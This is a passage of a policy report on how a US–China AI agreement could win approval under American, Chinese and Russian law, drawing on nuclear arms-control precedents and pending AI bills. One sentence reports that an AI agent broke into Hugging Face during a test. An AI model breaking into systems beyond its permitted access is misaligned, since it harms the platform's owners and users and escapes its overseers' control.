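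The 1972 opinion also shows what a president can do while Congress decides. Richard Nixon had signed two arms agreements with Moscow in May, and both governments promised that, before approval, they would do nothing that either agreement would prohibit. The Office of Legal Counsel found the promise lawful, though it admitted that "a technical argument to the contrary could be made". It reasoned that Nixon was asking Congress for approval and that the promise only kept both sides from undermining the agreements in the meantime. Either government could withdraw from the promise by announcing that it would not proceed.

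A president could use this reasoning to justify observing a limit on military AI training while Congress debated it. The argument would be much weaker if he never submitted the agreement. The opinion also came from lawyers who advise the president, and part of it is out of date. It said he could probably refuse to spend money Congress had provided for the affected weapons, but Congress restricted that power by law in 1974.

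### What the president must tell Congress

An agreement that avoids a vote may still have to be sent to Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which Congress expanded in 2022, requires the secretary of state to send the text of new international agreements every month to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, also covers "qualifying non-binding instruments". These are political commitments that could significantly affect foreign policy, or that the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about in writing.

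Each report must identify the legal authority for the agreement. For an agreement that has taken effect, it must also identify any new law or regulation needed to carry the agreement out fully. If Washington agreed to a compute limit, the State Department would therefore have to tell Congress whether the government needed new powers over AI companies. The law also requires Bessent's department to consult the secretary of state before concluding a binding agreement and to hand over the text within 15 days.

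Two exceptions matter for the understandings with China. The first covers non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. This law gives Congress no right to see them, even if a committee chair asks in writing. The memorandum on military crises in China's September list could fall under this exception if the Pentagon concluded it as a non-binding political commitment. A military subject does not by itself exempt an instrument, since the Congressional Research Service reports that the State Department disclosed a multilateral political understanding on the military use of AI.

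The second concerns spoken promises. The law requires officials to write down the substance of a binding oral agreement so that they can report it, but it doesn't explicitly require this for non-binding ones. The Congressional Research Service calls this a potential ambiguity. It clearly applies to the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which rests on Bessent's account of a conversation.

The law also helps outsiders check whether a written agreement has taken effect. The State Department must publish most of these texts within about 120 days of their taking effect. If the September incident channel rests on a written instrument that took effect on 25 September, the text should appear by late January 2027. If it does not appear, a text may still exist, because the department does not always meet its deadlines. In June 2026 Congress's auditors urged the department to make its reporting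 faster and more complete. The publisher of Lawfare, a national security website, is suing over late and missing texts, and on 31 August a federal court let most of the case go ahead.

### A law to bind the companies

The president would need authority from Congress to limit commercial AI training, whether or not the limit counted as arms control. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress, although he said the Korean War required it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it held that even a treaty approved by the Senate does not automatically become law that American courts can enforce. A president could try to stretch existing powers over exports or defence production to cover AI training at home, but companies would have strong grounds to challenge this in court.

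Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to require developers to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It did not ban such runs. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, although the Act had not changed. A requirement with the threshold written into law would have stayed in force.

Congress can pass the law that carries out a treaty well after the Senate approves the treaty itself. The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and the treaty entered into force that month. Congress did not pass the law that let international inspectors into private chemical plants until October 1998, and inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000. The law also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of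 the country for analysis. Other governments could copy those exceptions, so the law weakened the inspections that the treaty relied on.

An AI law would need at least five kinds of provision to support a limit like those described earlier:

- a licence for training above a threshold, which an agency could adjust within bounds that Congress set;
- a duty on companies to report serious incidents within hours;
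- a right of entry for American inspectors, and for foreign ones if the agreement allowed them;
- permission to share selected company data with Beijing, with penalties for leaks;
- fines, and the power to stop a run that broke the rules.

Foreign inspection would be the hardest of these to pass. Companies would object that inspections would expose trade secrets, and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, might require inspectors to get a warrant when an owner refused entry.

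None of the bills introduced or announced in 2026 would supply the whole package. The table compares the main ones.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status | What an agreement with China would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers keep the means to shut down their systems, and let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown | In a House committee on 26 November | Faster reports, and reports of accidents during tests |
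| FRONTIER Act | Require risk plans, incident reports and independent reviews | In a House committee on 17 September | A limit on training and powers for treaty inspectors |
| SAFE AI Act | Require safety plans and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency powers | Outline published on 19 November | A bill text |
| Liccardo–Kiley bill | Direct the government to negotiate verifiable safeguards and a hotline with China | Announced in September | Laws to carry out whatever the negotiators agreed |

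The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government the most power over a running system. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A system offered to others would be covered only if it had also earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says the Homeland Security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown.

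But its reporting rules would not support a good incident channel. Companies would have 15 days to report, so a government could not keep a promise to warn Beijing within six hours. The bill also leaves out incidents during structured testing. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. That breach and the invented Guangdong incident both began inside a test, so the bill might not require companies to report either.

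The other domestic bills are at an early stage. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the AI bills cleared by a House committee had reached the floor. Jay Obernolte, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, hoped for a hearing on it in November and thought the parts of his wider AI package might form a single bill for a vote in December. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still seeking comments on their text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

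These bills also differ on how much states may regulate AI. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding some new duties for AI developers, while the SAFE AI Act would let states go further than federal law. Although this dispute is unrelated to China, it could delay the law that an agreement with China would depend on.

### Four nuclear agreements

The Senate has never voted on an AI treaty with a rival, so past nuclear agreements offer the closest comparison.

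| Agreement | Signature | Vote | Entry into force | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 26 May 1972 | House 329–7; Senate 88–2 | 3 October 1972 | Dispute over larger Soviet missile forces |
| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | Senate 93–5 | 1 June 1988 | Details of inspections, and who could reinterpret the treaty |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | Senate 48–51, rejected | Not in force | Two years without a hearing, then doubts about detection and ageing weapons |
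| New START | 8 April 2010 | Senate 71–26 | 5 February 2011 | Demands for spending on nuclear weapons, and missile defence |

The SALT I interim agreement is an example of approval by joint resolution. It froze the number of Soviet and American missile launchers for up to five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller treaty. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces an account that describes it as "a holding action". Nixon submitted the accompanying ABM Treaty to the Senate alone but sent the interim agreement to both houses. According to a State Department letter of transmittal, the interim agreement could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did too. Congress approved the interim agreement on 30 September (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972), and the governments exchanged notices of acceptance three days later.

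Congress approved the agreement by large majorities despite a serious objection to its unequal limits. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based missile launchers and the United States 1,054. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, persuaded Congress to add a request that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Gerald Ford followed that request two years later at Vladivostok, where he sought equal totals. Congress could likewise use its vote approving an interim AI agreement to request terms for the final one, such as preserving the American lead in computing power.

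The INF Treaty moved almost as fast, although it needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate and included unusually intrusive inspections. In May 1988 Senate leaders delayed the debate until American and Soviet officials had settled disagreements about what inspectors could examine. Senators also insisted that a later president could not reinterpret the treaty without their agreement. Both demands made the text firmer. Reagan's summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow served as a deadline, and the Senate voted on 27 May, two days before the two leaders met.

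Bill Clinton submitted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the Senate in September 1997, and Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held it in committee for two years. When Democrats pressed for action, the Republican leadership scheduled a vote within about two weeks. Clinton lacked the votes and asked for a postponement, but did not get one. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small secret tests and that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing. The treaty fell 19 votes short. Yet the United States has continued, as a political choice, the pause in explosive nuclear testing that it began in 1992.

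The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010, after Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. The vote came shortly before a less favourable Senate took office. Senators also recorded their understanding that the treaty did not restrict American missile defences beyond its express terms. With an AI treaty, senators could similarly ask for more military AI funding in return for accepting limits on commercial models. That trade might win votes but make Beijing doubt the treaty's purpose.

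These four cases do not show that a joint resolution is always faster than a treaty. SALT I took about four months and the INF Treaty less than six, and both had the support of a popular president and few opponents. The choice of procedure matters most when 60 to 66 senators support an agreement, because a joint resolution could then pass but a treaty would fail.

### The nuclear agreement with China that waited for 12 years

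The closest precedent for an AI agreement with China may be the 1985 agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation, which would have let American companies sell reactors there. Nuclear technology, like AI, has both civilian and military uses. The two governments initialled a text in April 1984, when Reagan visited Beijing. His administration then held it back for more than a year because of suspicions that China was helping Pakistan build a nuclear weapon. The governments signed it on 23 July 1985.

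Verification was the weak point. As a nuclear-armed state, China did not have to accept the full international inspections that other buyers did. The agreement did not require them either, and left the two governments to arrange exchanges of information and visits later through diplomatic channels. Members of Congress saw that American equipment might arrive in China before anyone knew how the United States would check its use.

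Congress approved the agreement in December 1985, but its joint resolution barred exports under it until the president certified, among other things, that the arrangements for visits and information would ensure peaceful use and that China had given further details of its policy against spreading nuclear weapons. Although the agreement entered into force on 30 December, American companies still could not sell reactors under it.

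After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Congress added more conditions. A law of February 1990 suspended nuclear cooperation and required further assurances before it could resume. In the mid-1990s American officials learned that a Chinese company had sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are parts for machines that enrich uranium. Under American pressure, China promised in May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities outside international inspection. In 1997 it introduced new controls on nuclear exports, joined a group of supplier countries and agreed not to start new nuclear projects with Iran.

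Clinton made the required certifications in January 1998, and the agreement became usable that March after a period for Congress to review them, more than 12 years after it was signed. The conditions cannot explain all of the delay, since the Tiananmen killings and China's dealings with Pakistan would have made any president cautious. The conditions did give Washington something to offer when China tightened its policy, though Beijing had other reasons for the change, including its wish for better relations and reactor technology. American companies lost business because of the delay. French companies won the early work on the Daya Bay nuclear plant, and Westinghouse did not sign its first major reactor contract in China until 2007.

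Congress could treat an exchange of AI testing methods similarly, approving the agreement but withholding sensitive material until the president certified that Chinese companies were not copying American models or passing dangerous ones to third countries. The drafters could reduce this risk by settling the arrangements for visits and records before they submit the agreement. In 1985, the promise to arrange these later gave Congress its clearest reason to impose conditions.

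### How Congress can insert itself

Congress can also demand a role in an agreement that the president never meant to submit. While Obama was negotiating with Iran in 2015, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act by 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. The law covered any agreement with Iran on its nuclear programme, whether or not it was legally binding, so Obama could not avoid review by calling the deal a political commitment. He had to send Congress the full text, its annexes and an assessment of how well Washington could verify Iranian compliance. During the review, he could not lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed. The review lasted 60 days because he submitted the deal in the summer.

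Opponents of a treaty can block it with 34 senators. Under the review law, opponents of the Iran deal instead had to pass a resolution of disapproval and then override Obama's expected veto, which would have taken two-thirds of both houses. On 10 September they got 58 votes to end debate in the Senate but needed 60, so Obama never had to veto the resolution. The deal went ahead although a majority of senators opposed it.

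The same law later helped Trump, who disliked the deal. It required regular certifications about Iran's compliance and the value of continued sanctions relief, and he refused to make one in October 2017, seven months before he withdrew. A similar law on AI could keep Congress regularly informed about a deal with China, but it would also give each new president a recurring occasion to leave.

Congress can state its own policy too. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed a law to keep a human in control of any decision to launch nuclear weapons. After Biden met Xi that November, Markey said that Xi's word to Biden did not bind the next two presidents, "which is why you need laws" (The Washington Times, 2023). His bill would have applied whatever Beijing did, so his argument was about American restraint as much as Chinese promises.

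The defence act that Biden signed on 23 December 2024 contains a weaker version of the same idea. It declares that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi had made their promise in Lima five weeks earlier, and the act gives the American half a basis in law that a new president cannot simply revoke. But it is a statement of policy with no penalty, and it does not mention conventional weapons or China's conduct.

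The Liccardo–Kiley bill would have Congress start the process. IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China* reports that the bill would remove legal barriers to limited talks between American and Chinese safety experts, give the US testing centre $100 million and require monthly reports on the negotiations. It would also direct the State Department to negotiate. That instruction might not survive a legal challenge, because one federal appeals court has ruled that Congress could not order the secretary of state to negotiate a treaty on sea turtles. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents have sometimes treated such orders as advice. The funding and reporting requirements are less vulnerable to legal challenge.

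Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a different plan in October. It would combine an emergency line to Beijing with mandatory safety standards and independent audits for American developers, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. Her plan would help close the gap left by the White House accord, because the government would learn of more incidents that it might have to report to China. Cantwell is in line to lead the committee in January.

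### When to involve Congress

Speed is the best reason to avoid a Senate vote. AI is getting cheaper so quickly that a threshold can become much less useful while senators debate it. A president acting alone can also change a procedure as soon as it fails. For an incident channel, that flexibility matters more than a formal vote because the first drafts of its procedures will probably contain mistakes.

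Secrecy is a weaker reason. Reports under the Case-Zablocki Act can include a classified annex, so Congress can examine how a test works without publishing it. Only the exception for defence and intelligence instruments offers real secrecy, and a president who used it for a major limit on weapons would risk Congress cutting off funding.

An agreement needs legislation from Congress if it has to bind private companies. Legislation is also useful when China must give up something it cannot quickly recover. China was a party to the Iran deal and saw Trump leave it, so it has good reason to discount a limit on AI that the next American president could drop on his first day, particularly if China would have stopped large projects or admitted inspectors by then. A statute cannot remove that risk, since a future Congress can repeal it and a president can enforce it weakly, but it makes a reversal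 slower and easier to see coming.

Congress can speed up approval by authorising agreements in advance. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the executive branch conclude data-sharing agreements with countries that meet detailed conditions, without a new vote to approve each one. An AI law could authorise a compute limit with China if the agreement included inspections, equal duties for both countries and a right to leave after a breach. Congress could keep a short period to disapprove the finished text. The same law could let an agency lower the threshold within a stated range. In a 1996 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Congress may even authorise a president to change American obligations under an arms control treaty, so later adjustments would not necessarily need another two-thirds vote.

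The president can conclude the incident channel as a sole executive agreement without waiting for any of this, and ask Congress for a law requiring companies to report accidents within hours. A compute limit should go to Congress much earlier, while negotiators are still discussing inspections, so that members can say which kinds of access they would accept before American officials promise Beijing more than the law will allow.

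## Getting approval in China and Russia

In China, most of the dispute over an agreement happens in private and earlier than in the United States, where much of it is public and comes after the president has signed. China's formal vote comes near the end of the process. Russia's parliament now usually follows the president, but in the 1990s it delayed a major nuclear treaty for years.

### Three routes in Chinese law

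China's 1990 treaty procedure law, in the text published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out three procedures for signed agreements. The most demanding requires approval by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), a body of about 170 members that acts for the full legislature between its annual sessions.

| Who must approve | Which agreements | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
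| NPC Standing Committee | Political treaties, such as those on peace or friendship; borders; extradition and judicial assistance; agreements that conflict with Chinese law; agreements that the parties make subject to ratification; others that require it | The president signs the instrument of ratification |
| State Council, China's cabinet | Other agreements that need approval under its own rules or the agreement's terms | The premier signs an instrument of approval, or the foreign ministry confirms approval by diplomatic note |
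| Neither | Everything else | Officials file the text with the State Council, or with the foreign ministry if a single ministry concluded it |

After the Standing Committee approves a treaty, China is not bound until the foreign ministry exchanges or deposits the president's instrument. Withdrawing follows the same procedure as joining, so on paper a Chinese president cannot withdraw from such a treaty unilaterally, as American presidents have done.

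Chinese law also limits what negotiators can concede. The State Council must approve the Chinese draft of any agreement made in the name of the state or the government, and must approve it again if the talks change it in important ways. A Chinese delegation may therefore refuse new wording on the spot because it lacks permission to accept it.

Chinese regulations in force since January 2023 add a political step. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022), officials must report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them. Government lawyers must also check the text before signature, and the regulations list ten types of treaty that go to the Standing Committee. China Justice Observer's *China promulgates regulations for conclusion of international treaties* lists time limits for steps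 such as signing a treaty and submitting it to the State Council, but none for the Standing Committee's vote.

### Applying the rules to AI

China has not said which route it would use for an AI agreement with the United States, so the table is inferred from the 1990 law and the 2023 regulations.

| Promise | Likely route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | State Council, with no Standing Committee vote | It would need several ministries to share information |
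| Political commitment on military AI | The party leadership and the military command | It creates no legal obligation, so the treaty law does not apply |
| Binding treaty on military AI | Central Committee, State Council, then Standing Committee | It concerns national security and would probably count as a political treaty |
| Binding compute limit | Central Committee, State Council, then Standing Committee | It affects vital economic and security interests and would probably include a ratification clause |

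In China, a single ministry can sign an agreement within its own powers, but the State Council must decide if the agreement involves another ministry's powers or a matter of major importance. An incident channel would involve both, because the office answering it would need facts from the internet regulator, the police and the security services.

Military agreements fit the 1990 law less well, because it describes the roles of the State Council and its departments, while the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The crisis memorandum that China announced in September would presumably need the commission's consent, regardless of the civilian ministries' views.

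American negotiators could ensure that the Standing Committee votes on a compute limit by asking for a ratification clause. The committee would then have to publish the treaty in its bulletin, giving outsiders an official Chinese text to compare with the English one.

China could bind its companies more easily than the United States could, because the State Council can issue regulations without a legislative vote. Chinese arms control rules listed in China Daily include regulations on controlled chemicals and separate lists of the chemicals they cover. China could set a compute limit the same way, with the thresholds in a separate list.

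### Why an easy vote can take years

The Standing Committee seldom refuses what the leadership sends it. The National People's Congress' *Rules of Procedure of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2022) require the committee to uphold the party's leadership. In its 2023 work report, the NPC Standing Committee (2023) counted 14 decisions to ratify or join treaties and important agreements. The committee has some independence. In 1999, a highway tax bill fell one vote short, though the committee passed it later that year.

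The main uncertainty is when a treaty reaches the Standing Committee. China and Vietnam signed an extradition treaty on 7 April 2015. Xinhua's *China ratifies extradition treaty with Vietnam* (2019) reports that the committee received it more than four years later, on 22 August 2019, and approved it four days after that. Even after a treaty is submitted, the 15-member Council of Chairpersons can keep it off the agenda. The council formally proposes each session's agenda but in effect decides it, according to NPC Observer (2023), which tracks the legislature.

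A treaty that the leadership wants can move much faster. China and other governments signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia among the signatories. The Standing Committee approved the agreement on 6 November, just over 16 weeks later, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The foreign ministry told reporters that China was the first country to approve it, and Xinhua reported that 38 countries had become founding members by then.

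This is the clearest evidence of how quickly China can approve an AI treaty, but the circumstances were favourable. Xi had promoted the organisation himself, and China will host it. A limit on Chinese training runs would require China to give something up, and it would have to satisfy officials who would lose from it.

### Agreement before the vote

Under the 2023 regulations, the party leadership must hear about a major treaty before China concludes it. Outsiders know little about what happens after that, because the party does not publish its deliberations on treaties. They have to infer who might object from the posts officials hold.

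Asia Society points to two members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the internet regulator, and Asia Society expects the regulator's warnings about AI to reach the top quickly through him. Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and science policy. Cai's side of the system will probably stress threats to party control and Ding's will probably stress growth, but there is no public record of either man's views on a compute limit.

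The Chinese military's science and technology commission runs groups in cities including Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen that look for commercial advances with military uses. Officers who depend on commercial AI would have reason to oppose a limit on it, though this too is inference.

Personnel changes can also disrupt work between ministries. The Standing Committee session that approved the AI organisation also removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology. His ministry helps set technical standards for AI, so a new minister might have to approve positions that Li had already accepted.

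### The test ban treaty without a vote

China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. In 2000 the government said it had submitted the treaty to the legislature. By December 2026, China had not ratified it, and the legislature's Standing Committee had held no public vote on it.

China has neither rejected the treaty nor withdrawn its signature. It announced a halt to nuclear testing in July 1996, says it still observes the halt, and hosts monitoring stations for the treaty's verification system. It may be delaying ratification because it would gain little by ratifying before the United States, whose Senate voted the treaty down in 1999 and without which the treaty cannot enter into force. China may also want to keep the option of testing, since it has carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. Both explanations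 are inferences, because China's legislature has published no objections that another government could try to address.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. When American officials accused China in February 2026 of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, and Beijing denied it, neither government could use an inspection to settle the matter.

### Local officials and companies

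Even if Beijing approved a compute limit, provinces and cities would still have to enforce it. Local officials have often won promotion by delivering growth and investment, which gives them a reason to protect a successful AI developer. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. Their behaviour changed when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them.

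How well the comparison with AI holds depends on where negotiators set the limit on training compute. Air pollution came from a huge number of factories and boilers, while only a few organisations could assemble enough chips for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so central ministries could watch those sites directly. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cover many more sites, including data centres backed by provincial governments, because about 1,000 advanced chips could finish a run of that size in a month. The pollution campaign also suggests that local resistance defeats a policy only when the central government tolerates it.

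A treaty that relied on an independent regulator, as the campaign group ControlAI has proposed, would work poorly in China. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. Regulators with the leadership's support could stop a forbidden training run just as quickly. But the leadership could also tell them to ignore one, so a rival would need evidence from another source. A more realistic model is the one already used at some Chinese civil nuclear sites, which international inspectors visit alongside national authorities.

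Companies might evade the limit without help from officials. In 2023 security researchers found that an app from the shopping company Pinduoduo exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data. That case shows that internal checks at a large Chinese company can fail, but it is weak evidence that Chinese companies cheat more than others, since Volkswagen hid illegal emissions from American regulators for years. Asia Society reported that companies resisted early government efforts to list their data. This is more relevant, because checks on AI training would need similar records. American export controls add a motive specific to China, since a company that had obtained smuggled chips would have good reason to hide them from any inspection whose findings might reach Washington.

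### Russia and START II

Russia's constitution and its 1995 law on treaties require parliament to approve any agreement that concerns disarmament, arms control or the country's defence capability, or that would change federal law. The president or the government submits a ratification bill to the State Duma, the lower house, where it needs 226 of 450 votes. The upper house, the Federation Council, must then approve it before the president signs. A compute limit that covered training military AI models would need parliament's approval, while an agreement between agencies on who answers a hotline probably would not.

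Deputies can write conditions into the bill, as they did with START II, which George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed on 3 January 1993. The treaty would have cut each country to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

The ban affected Russia more because Russia kept most of its warheads on such missiles, while the United States kept more of its own on submarines. Russia would have had to build hundreds of single-warhead missiles to match American numbers, and it could hardly afford them. Yeltsin submitted the treaty to the Duma in June 1995, and elections that December made the Communists its largest party. The US Senate approved the treaty in January 1996 by 87 votes to 4, but the Duma did not act.

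The two governments tried to make the terms easier. In 1997 they signed a protocol that moved the deadline for the cuts from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007. They also signed separate agreements on which missile defences the ABM Treaty allowed. The Duma was preparing to vote in December 1998 but postponed the vote when American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. It was again preparing to vote in spring 1999 when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

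A friendlier Duma took office after the elections of December 1999, and Vladimir Putin wanted START II approved. Deputies passed it on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131. But the law barred Russia from exchanging instruments of ratification until the United States had ratified the 1997 protocol and the missile defence agreements. Bill Clinton never sent those to the Senate, where Republicans wanted fewer limits on missile defence. The two legislatures had therefore approved START II on different terms.

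George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. START II never entered into force. The United States still retired its ten-warhead MX missiles by 2005, while Russia kept heavy missiles that the treaty would have banned.

An AI agreement could fail in the same way if negotiators revised its thresholds after one legislature had voted. They could avoid this by submitting the same text to both legislatures at about the same time and deciding beforehand which later changes would need a new vote.

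### The end of New START

The Duma has caused fewer difficulties since then. It approved New START in January 2011 by 350 votes to 96, a month after the US Senate. Ten years later, both houses of the Russian parliament approved a five-year extension on the same day. Parliament also voted in 2023 to revoke Russia's 2000 ratification of the test ban, a change Putin presented as matching the American position.

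Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty allowed only one extension, which had already been used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he called for a new, modernised treaty instead of an extension. Within a week Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the Duma that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This conditional political commitment by one side was weaker than the restraint after SALT II, which both governments had promised. It also came without inspections.

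### How delay looks from outside

| Capital | What outsiders can see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Hearings, conditions, vote counts, a treaty waiting in committee | Private bargaining for senators' votes |
| Moscow | The bill, its conditions, postponed and completed votes | Whether the president is pressing deputies to approve |
| Beijing | Meetings held or cancelled, the Standing Committee's agenda and decisions | Objections from party leaders, ministries or the military |

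Beijing's approval process is the least visible to outsiders, so other governments tend to look for clues in when talks are held or stopped. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. Other dialogues had already stopped during Trump's first term, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control*. State media also give some hints. A month after New START expired, the party's newspaper said in a commentary headline that China would not fall into an American arms control "trap", as translated in Tracking People's Daily's *China's 2026 Legislative Agenda* (2026).

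Silence can also come before approval. *The Core of Observing the Conclusion of Treaties and Agreements* (Chang, 2024) recounts that the Chinese government published draft rules on concluding treaties in 2017 and then appeared to make no progress for more than five years. In October 2022 the government issued the regulations now in force, without explaining the gap. A foreign observer in 2021 could not have told whether the rules had been abandoned.

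Negotiators can make such silences easier to interpret by having an AI agreement require each government to submit the text for domestic approval within 90 days of signing, and to notify the other by diplomatic note once it has done so. China's State Council decides when to send a treaty to the Standing Committee, so Beijing could promise to meet the deadline without committing the legislature to approve the agreement. A missed deadline would then show that the government, not the legislature, was responsible for the delay.
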